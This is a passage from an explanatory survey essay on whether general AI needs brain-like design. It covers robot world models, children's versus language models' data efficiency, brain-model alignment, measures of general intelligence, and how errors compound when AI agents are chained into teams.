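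4. The arm makes the first movement, looks again, and repeats the process.

V-JEPA 2 is the largest test of the idea described in *RoboJEPA* (2026). It learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from a small amount of robot data, and could move objects with a robot arm without training on the particular tasks. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated pixels. A 16-second delay is acceptable when shelving a cup, but too long for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching one. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) also points to this delay, which comes from searching through sequences of actions while the robot waits.

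V-JEPA 2 does some of what Lake and LeCun asked for, but it did not learn as a baby does. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would need about 170 years to watch the million hours of video it trained on. Language models also learned a good deal about causes from text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built its own world models during tests. So Lake and colleagues may well have been right that a general system needs world models, but there is now less reason to think that engineers must build in the basic knowledge. The stronger argument for copying people is that machines need far more data than people do to reach the same point.

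### How much language a learner needs

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper limit on what children hear by age three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for an average college-age person. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion word fragments, or about 25 trillion words if a fragment is about three quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English.

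In BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on text closer in quantity to the language a child encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of a three-year-old's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Model in BabyLM's smaller track | 10 million | 0.25 |
| Three-year-old, at most | 40 million | 1 |
| Model in BabyLM's larger track | 100 million | 2.5 |
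| Person of college age | 350 million | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 25 trillion | about 620,000 |

A person taking in words at a college student's average pace would need about 1.4 million years to reach the number DeepSeek's model was trained on. This comparison slightly exaggerates the human advantage, because people encounter words in much richer surroundings. A toddler who hears "spoon" can often see one and may have it in her mouth.

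Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters learn a surprising amount of grammar but still fall short of people. The usual test, BLiMP, contains pairs of sentences such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results. The best model in the review scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 percent for individual people.

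The gap is wider for the constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, not the first: "is the man who is tall happy?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to work out such rules from experience alone, so they must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer hardly beat guessing on questions like this.

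Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models have not refuted Chomsky, but that the models' failures don't prove him right either. A different learner with no built-in grammar might succeed where these models failed. Large models handle grammar well, but they learn it from what Bazin and colleagues call "inhuman amounts of data".

The latest BabyLM results show uneven progress. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the top model on the smaller track's public leaderboard, developed by an autonomous AI research system, had an overall score of 42.25 as of September 8, 2026. This score averages nine very different measures, including how well a model's predictions match human reading times, so it is not the percentage of English the model knows. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5, the ten models they compared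 scored between 36 and 41. On the larger track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a best score of 59.54 on a test of elementary world knowledge, where guessing would score about 50.

*Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar pattern with transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months old. As the amount of text grew, models trained on the transcripts improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text, including stories. A few million words of conversation presumably leave out most of what a child learns by handling objects.

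Making training more like childhood has not been a reliable way to close the gap. Many BabyLM entrants have trained models on simple sentences before hard ones, but *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the network or its training objective worked better. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on speech addressed to children instead of encyclopedia articles. The models that were best at grammar also learned by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas a child hears the words of a sentence in order.

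Frank found a deeper difference by tracking the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age *t* in proportion to

*t*^*κ*

If *κ* is 1, each month of listening adds the same amount of evidence, and if it is higher, later months add more. Suppose a child has a 9 percent chance of saying "ladder" at 18 months. At 24 months, the chance would be about 12 percent if *κ* were 1 and about 68 percent if *κ* were 10.6, the lowest of Frank's estimates for children, which ranged up to 13.3. For language models, including ones he trained on 24 million words of speech to children, *κ* was about 1.

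Children therefore seem to become much better at learning words, while these models keep learning at the same rate. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and that they use the language they already know to learn more. His evidence comes from parents' reports and fairly small models, and it doesn't identify the cause. If learning to learn explains most of the acceleration, as Lake and colleagues might expect, a machine could perhaps speed up in the same way without a brain that matures.

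Large models already have a partial substitute. If a request defines a made-up word, the model will use it correctly in its answer without any change to its weights. But Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits behind this skill form only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion word fragments, several times what a college student has heard or read.

For subjects with plenty of text, developers have largely made up for inefficient learning by using more data. They can't do this for a family's private jokes or a machine that nobody has used before. A general system would have to learn such things from a few examples, though not necessarily the way a child does.

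### Memory that keeps changing

Brains also keep learning while they are in use. According to one influential theory, the brain does this with two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records a new experience quickly. It then replays the experience many times, partly during sleep, and the cortex gradually absorbs it alongside older memories. This arrangement would protect the brain from the catastrophic forgetting that occurs in neural networks.

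Sutton's complaint that a released model's weights stop changing is still broadly true in 2026, and developers mostly work around it. DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million word fragments at once, which is about two weeks of language at the student's pace. An agent can also write notes to itself and read them later. Notes work well for a fact, such as that a client hates phone calls, but much less well for a skill, such as tuning a piano by ear. *DeepSeek-V4* lists "online learning", in which a model would keep learning while in use, among future paradigms that long inputs might help researchers explore.

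Yang and colleagues tried to teach a small model a new skill without damaging its older ones. They continued training it on passages where it had to use distant clues, while also training it to keep its old predictions on ordinary text. Its overall score rose only slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25, but the method beat ordinary continued training and needed nothing like a hippocampus. In separate experiments, they found that a model could recover its old score on familiar items and still be unable to apply the same skill to new ones, so retesting on familiar items can underestimate forgetting.

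Sublime (2024) argued more broadly in *The AI Race* that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, because their inputs and outputs are fixed and changing these or the architecture means training again from scratch. This claim now looks too strong. In *RoboJEPA*, researchers kept V-JEPA's trained encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor to work with it. Language models also don't need a new input layer for every new tool, because the harness can describe the tool in words.

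Continual learning is probably the best candidate for an ability that general intelligence needs and current systems lack, but some proposed remedies are more brain-like than others. Replaying old material is fairly close to what the hippocampus seems to do. Cursor, however, pools data from thousands of users, which no brain can do.

### The need for a body

Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to deal with the physical world as skillfully as the living one. An artificial squirrel, for example, would have to judge a jump between two branches in the wind. They want researchers to focus less on language and games and more on abilities that all animals share, which evolved over more than 500 million years.

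The strongest argument that general intelligence needs the brain's design comes from the order in which abilities evolved. Animals could move, forage and avoid danger for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could talk. If evolution then added language and mathematics in a comparatively short time, perhaps most of what they require had already evolved, and abstract thought depends on the older skills. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador adds that even the simplest animals live for years without constant supervision, which AI agents cannot do.

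But AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. Language models learned to write software and prove theorems without first learning physical skills such as balance. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) calls their knowledge disembodied and concludes that they are, for now, a poor model of human language. That may be right, but a system can do human work well without being a good model of a person. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about color from conversation, so some knowledge that seems to depend on a particular sense can be learned without it.

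How much a body matters also depends on what counts as general intelligence. A machine that can't move around might still qualify if the standard covers only cognitive tasks. Robots are far from meeting a standard that includes nursing and plumbing, and slowly moving single objects, as V-JEPA 2 does, is a modest start.

Zador also points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while AI chips need thousands. This is a good reason to study brains if electricity is expensive, but a machine that uses more power isn't necessarily less intelligent.

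### Predicting a brain from a language model

Some researchers have suggested that language models are already more like brains than their designs would lead us to expect. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which people listen to a story or read one while a scanner records their brain activity:

1. The researchers give the same text to a language model and record its activations, the numbers that its units produce for each word.
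2. For each small region of the brain, they use part of the recording to find the weights that best turn the activations into the region's activity.
3. They use those weights to predict the region's activity during the rest of the text, and measure how closely the prediction follows the recording.

If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the activations and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, the prediction is

predicted activity = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

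The correlation between predicted and recorded activity is often called a brain score. A perfect match would score 1, but recordings are noisy, so researchers usually compare the score with the best any model could do. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models this way and found that the best ones predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some sets of recordings.

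That result is impressive, but a high score can have uninteresting causes. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) lists several, including the timing of the words and how common they are. Brain scans also change slowly, so each measurement resembles the one before it. If the researchers test their weights on moments right next to those used to fit them, almost any slowly changing set of numbers may do well. They therefore need to check how much adding a model's activations improves predictions made from simple features like word rate.

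A high score may also reveal little about how the brain and the model work. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages tested. If brains and models matched because both predict the next word, the layers with the best brain scores should also stand out on a measure of prediction. They didn't, nor did they stand out on a measure of how far each layer compresses information. The match seems to be real, but it is weak evidence that the brain and the model perform the same computation.

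### Whether different models come to agree

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If they are right, brains might be converging on the same representation too.

To test this, researchers can give 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten others that each model represents most similarly. For a picture of a dog in snow, both lists might include wolves and sledges. If the two lists share three items, the overlap is 0.3. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16, and they acknowledged that it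 was unclear whether this was strong or weak agreement.

Critics have since found problems with the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, shows that some similarity scores rise simply because larger models produce longer lists of numbers. Larger models also have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best match among all pairs of layers has more chances of finding a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures and captions, so that the dog's picture might go with a teapot's caption, and checking how high the scores went by chance.

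After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the models' overall layout disappeared, but the models still matched on which items were close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that they did not match on how far apart those neighbors were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the question is still open, because the correction for choosing the best layers may itself have removed the overall convergence. On the other side, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that ability and similarity are linked only under the measure based on neighbors.

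*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) casts doubt on what the similarity means. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were more alike in how they processed their input than in how they reached an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random weights were even more similar than trained ones, so some of the likeness must come from the models' shared architecture.

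Even firm evidence of convergence wouldn't show that machines need to resemble brains. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect them to resemble people in some ways. And if all capable systems did end up with similar representations, the reason might be the world they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against inferring a single underlying reality directly from agreement between models, and a conclusion about brains would require a further inference.

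Very different ways of learning can also produce similar representations. If a network that learned by predicting text came to represent the world as a brain does, that would be evidence that general intelligence doesn't need the brain's way of learning.

Some researchers want models to resemble the brain for a different purpose. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model of biological intelligence should match a brain's behavior and also match its internal activity as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. This is a sensible standard for explaining the brain. The researchers also accept that the brain may not be the upper limit of intelligence, so a machine could fail their test because it is more intelligent than a brain.

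To find out whether a system needs its resemblance to the brain, researchers have to remove the resemblance and see which abilities decline. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports such an experiment on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The researchers trained one version to keep its match with brain recordings of people reading a Harry Potter book, and another to lose it. The second version's match fell significantly for six participants, but the two versions were about equally good at modeling language. Language modeling is only one ability, though, and the second version may have become worse at others that depend on understanding text.

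## How to measure breadth

A system can be very good at one task and bad at another, so anyone who claims that a machine is generally intelligent needs a way to measure breadth, whether the machine imitates a brain or combines many narrow systems. That requires deciding which tasks to include, how much each one counts, and whether strength at one can make up for weakness at another. The same collection of narrow systems can look nearly general or almost incapable, depending on these decisions.

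### Every possible environment

The most ambitious measure doesn't mention human abilities at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a coin-guessing game or chess. They cap the total reward in each environment at 1, and give an agent the score

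Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the cap. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

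There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. It seems possible to accept the razor as a rule for guessing without agreeing that success in simple environments is better evidence of intelligence.

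The weights give specialists very low scores. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever action has been best rewarded. The crude learner ranks higher because it gains a little in a vast number of environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Suppose a description of chess takes 20 bits, which is unrealistically few, and a description of a guessing game takes 5. A perfect chess player scores 2^(−20), or about 0.000001, from chess. A learner that collects half the reward in the guessing game scores 0.5 × 2^(−5), or about 0.016. It would take the combined scores of 16,384 perfect specialists, each in a different game as complex as chess, to equal the learner's score.

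The formula still leaves room for the assembly view, because it puts no limits on what is inside an agent. An assembly could contain the crude learner, or a service that builds new specialists. Legg and Hutter accept that a huge table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments, and such a table is close to an assembly with one specialist for every situation. The formula counts against a small, fixed set of specialists, but an assembly that can handle simple new games may do well.

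Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn the idea into a practical test. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess very short to describe. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents, but they have no elegant solution. They also don't know how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. A machine might outscore people and still be unable to do most human jobs.

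### Ten human abilities

Other researchers take people as the standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They get their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

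| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, and their totals no longer describe current AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still uses the 2025 scores, so they are being cited as if they were current.

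The zeros for storing memories reflect the problem Sutton complained about, that a released model doesn't keep what it learns. Developers work around it with very long inputs, and they add search tools because models misremember facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. This matters for the composition question because a language model with a search engine is already a small assembly. If the search engine's contribution doesn't count, every assembly starts at a disadvantage. But they object to long inputs mainly on practical grounds, because long inputs are expensive and fail on jobs that build up context over weeks. A separate memory component that worked for weeks would avoid those problems, and they themselves suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

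*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that taking the list of ten abilities from psychology prevents a developer from leaving out the ones its model lacks, because the theory fixes the list in advance. The paper adds that breadth here means covering different domains, and doesn't require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. Ten excellent specialists, one for each ability, might therefore come close to full marks. They would have to share information, because some of the tests combine abilities. To answer questions about a film, for example, a system has to see, hear and remember. But working out a hidden rule from feedback alone, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, is worth only 1 point in 100.

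The list also leaves out physical abilities because the test is meant for minds, not sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory domains that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from an earlier list of sixteen, which covered smell, touch and bodily movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability. A system with no body but perfect marks in everything else would score 50 percent on that measure, but could score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

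### Strong points and weak ones

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. They warn that a system could reach 90 percent while scoring 0 for storing memories, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with that memory deficit deserves to be called generally intelligent.

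Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores, each as a percentage of the human standard, a whole family of averages has the form

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues used for teams of coders and writers. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score lowers the result.

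Take a system that scores 100 for nine abilities and 1 for the tenth:

- arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 1) / 10 = 90.1
- geometric mean: (100⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 63.1
- harmonic mean: 10 / (9/100 + 1/1) ≈ 9.2

Fourati's own score averages *M* over every value of *p* from −1 to 1. The next table compares the same system with one whose weak ability has improved slightly, and with one that is mediocre at everything.

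| Ten abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 56 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 77 |
| All at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean puts the first system 30 points above the mediocre one, and the harmonic mean puts it 51 points below. Raising the weak ability from 1 to 10 adds less than a point to the arithmetic mean but about 43 to the harmonic mean. On Fourati's score, GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (Fourati starts from 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the total above.)

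Of these rules, the arithmetic mean is the most lenient toward an unfinished collection of specialists. Each new specialist adds its full score to the total, and a missing one removes only its own share. Under the harmonic mean, a collection with nine excellent specialists and none for the tenth task scores very low. But a collection with a good specialist for each ability would score well under any of these rules, and engineers can often improve the weakest specialist without disturbing the rest. The stricter rules also penalize a single learner if it has gaps.

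The choice between the rules depends on how real tasks use abilities. Suppose the scores are success rates. If each job needs only one ability, and all ten come up equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of jobs the system gets right. If every job needs all ten abilities, and each can fail independently, that share is the product of the success rates. The system with nine perfect abilities would then succeed 1 percent of the time, which is lower than its harmonic mean. Most work needs more than one ability but not all ten. Being good at calculus can't make up for deafness in a hospital interpreter, but a translator of old letters doesn't need to hear.

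Fourati argues for a harsher rule partly because poor working memory limits how well people reason, and the weakest component often limits a machine. That is a good reason to doubt the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't justify this range of *p* in particular. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, because the percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are, and results on an easier test would have been closer to 58.

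The harsher averages are also sensitive to small technical choices. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If GPT-5 had scored 1 percent instead of 0 for storing memories, the mean would have been about 39. The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5's 70 percent for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five narrower scores, one of which is 0. Fourati calculates that the geometric mean of those five would be 19 with the original weights and about 5 with equal weights.

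### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun thinks it is a mistake to treat people as the standard of generality. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people are highly specialized but can't see it. He argued that people are terrible at chess compared with computers, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through so many positions.

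Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. But he said the brain could in theory learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

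Both arguments have a weakness. Hassabis's "enough time" could be a million years, and an ability that takes that long to learn is no use to anyone. LeCun's example is about how well people play, not how many things they can learn. A grandmaster who loses to a computer has still learned chess, and can probably also cook, drive and comfort a friend.

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that people, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They want the field to give up AGI as its goal and aim for systems that can learn to beat people at anything people do, and can also learn useful things that people can't. Their measure is how fast a system acquires new skills.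 They expect the best results from specialized systems, joined into larger ones where necessary, and think different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry.

One of their reasons is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. Suppose a program has seen three zeros and has to predict the next binary digit. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be a one as a zero, and no prediction method beats any other. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. The theorem also doesn't rule out a system that is good at most of what people do, since human tasks are a small, patterned subset of all possible tasks.

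Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is stronger. A network that has to learn two unrelated tasks may do worse at both, an effect called negative transfer, while a specialist can use all its capacity for one. They acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, and that a broad system might keep up with specialists by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. Those parts would then be specialists within one system.

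The preference for specialists supports the assembly view, but the measure is harder for an assembly to do well on. Like Chollet's definition, it gives no credit for existing skills, so an assembly would do badly if its engineers needed a month to build each new specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the test to useful tasks but don't define usefulness, so they still have to decide which new skills to test, and the problem of weights remains.

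LeCun and Hassabis disagreed less about what AI could do at the time. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos in January that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also denied that large language models were a path to human-level intelligence.

### The claim that AGI is already here

A few weeks later, four researchers argued in the journal *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks recommend judging machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence and not by a single decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels:

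- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that the best language models meet the first two, and that the third is unnecessary because very few people meet it. That last point is fair, since a definition of human-level intelligence shouldn't exclude nearly all humans.

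Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, replied with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The distinction is important, but gaming can't explain all of the models' successes. A longer version of the reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, mentions that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. The answers weren't known beforehand, so nobody could have trained the models on them.

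*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer. It criticizes Chen and his colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence" as the same thing, and it describes human-level intelligence as a set of interrelated abilities. On that view, the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 only 57 percent a few months earlier, and much of the difference comes from how each group uses evidence. Chen and his colleagues infer a general ability from impressive performances, while Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately. The inference is usually safe with people, since a student who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad will almost certainly remember a new classmate's name the next day. But GPT-5 could do olympiad mathematics and still scored 0 for storing memories.

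### Abilities that come apart

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect machines to be superhuman at some tasks and make absurd mistakes at others, because their architecture and history differ from any animal's. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it works and behaves like ours, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't.

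They also deny that there is a single correct scale of general intelligence. If one formula rates a system at 3.56, they say, another formula that is about as plausible will give a very different result. The same ten scores average 90.1 by one method and 9.2 by another, which supports their claim. But some comparisons don't depend on the formula. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it comes out ahead on any sensible average of those scores, whatever the weights. A single learner and an assembly, though, would probably each be better at something, so which one counted as broader would depend on the weights.

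Chilson and Schwitzgebel, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, think that different skills are often poorly correlated even in people. The theory behind the ten abilities suggests otherwise, and Fourati describes a consistent finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Machines' abilities may also be somewhat correlated, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which a range of abilities improved as pre-training used more computing power. But models can improve together at nine abilities while all still scoring zero on the tenth.

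A test designed for people could miss abilities that a machine lacks. Psychologists found the broad abilities by studying how people differ, so their data would not reveal an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree. For example, nobody tests whether adults still know after lunch what they were trying to do before it. Machines could lack some of these abilities, and so could a system assembled from specialists, even if each specialist passed every human test in its own field.

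Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single bizarre failure or high score doesn't show whether a system has general intelligence. They give the example of image recognition, where researchers can alter a picture of a strawberry so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network may then mistake it for a toy poodle. Critics have treated such mistakes as proof that the network understands nothing, but people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a machine that is immune to them.

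Frequent failures still matter. An evaluator could draw 300 jobs at random from a hospital's records and give them all to the same system. A system that fails 1 job in 100 would have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without a mistake, so a perfect run would be good evidence that the system fails less often than that. This evidence would apply only to that hospital's work and would not show how the system would do at a law firm, even if it had also passed the bar exam.

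## What happens when AI systems are joined

A system that fails one job in 100 is fairly reliable if each job stands alone. It is less reliable when each job depends on the one before, which is usually the case when AI systems are joined. In the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues imagined, if the agent that extracts the figures misreads a decimal point, the agent that analyzes them can do its work perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

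### Errors in a chain

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently of one another, the chance of success is

*p*^*n*

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A small improvement on a test of single steps, from 95 to 99 percent, more than doubles the chance of completing 20 steps without an error.

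The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that AI agents' success rates fell in much this way as tasks got longer. According to the forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, his analysis implies that an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete about 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

The risk of failure compounds with each step of a task, whether a single agent or an assembly of systems carries it out. But an assembly has extra steps, because information can be lost whenever one system hands its work to another. If 20 specialists each succeed 99 percent of the time, the chance that they all succeed is 82 percent. If each of the 19 handovers between them also succeeds 99 percent of the time, the overall chance of success drops to 68 percent.

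Checking between steps can recover much of the loss. Take the 20-step job with 95 percent reliability, and add a checker that catches four mistakes out of five, never rejects good work, and sends a failed step back for one more try. Each step now succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the whole job succeeds 79 percent of the time instead of 36. If the same checker looked only at the finished job and sent the whole thing back once, the figure would be 54 percent. It would also waste more work, repeating about ten steps per job on average, compared with fewer than one when it checks each step.

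The checker has to catch mistakes that the worker missed, which may be difficult if both are copies of the same model. A checker that caught one mistake in five would raise the success rate from 36 percent to only 44 percent.

### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured what teamwork does to agents built on language models. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

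- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system pools their results.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralized team, the agents send messages directly to one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk among themselves.

The researchers tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. They tested 260 combinations. Every combination got the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by doing more work, as it could in some earlier comparisons.

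| Task and team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, centralized | +80.8% |
| Web browsing, decentralized | +9.2% |
| Planning, least harmful team design | −39% |
| Planning, independent | −70% |

These changes are relative to a single agent's result. If a single agent completed 30 of 100 jobs, a gain of 80.8 percent would raise that to about 54, and a loss of 70 percent would lower it to 9.

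Whether a team of agents helps depends mostly on whether the task can be divided. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* explains that one agent can study revenue trends while another studies costs in financial analysis. In the planning task, each move changes which moves are possible next, so an agent needs to know every earlier move. Dividing a fixed computing budget among several agents also leaves each one less for reasoning. Kim and colleagues found a similar loss on tasks with many tools, such as office work with 16. This fits Ngo's doubts about splitting up the writing of an essay, although his example is harder to measure.

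The study also found that checking agents' work reduced how much errors multiplied. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, because one agent's mistake could pass straight into the final result. Centralized teams, where the orchestrator inspected work before combining it, still amplified them 4.4 times.

Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45 percent. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordinating agents remains. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and others that also found that the benefits of using multiple agents shrank as models improved.

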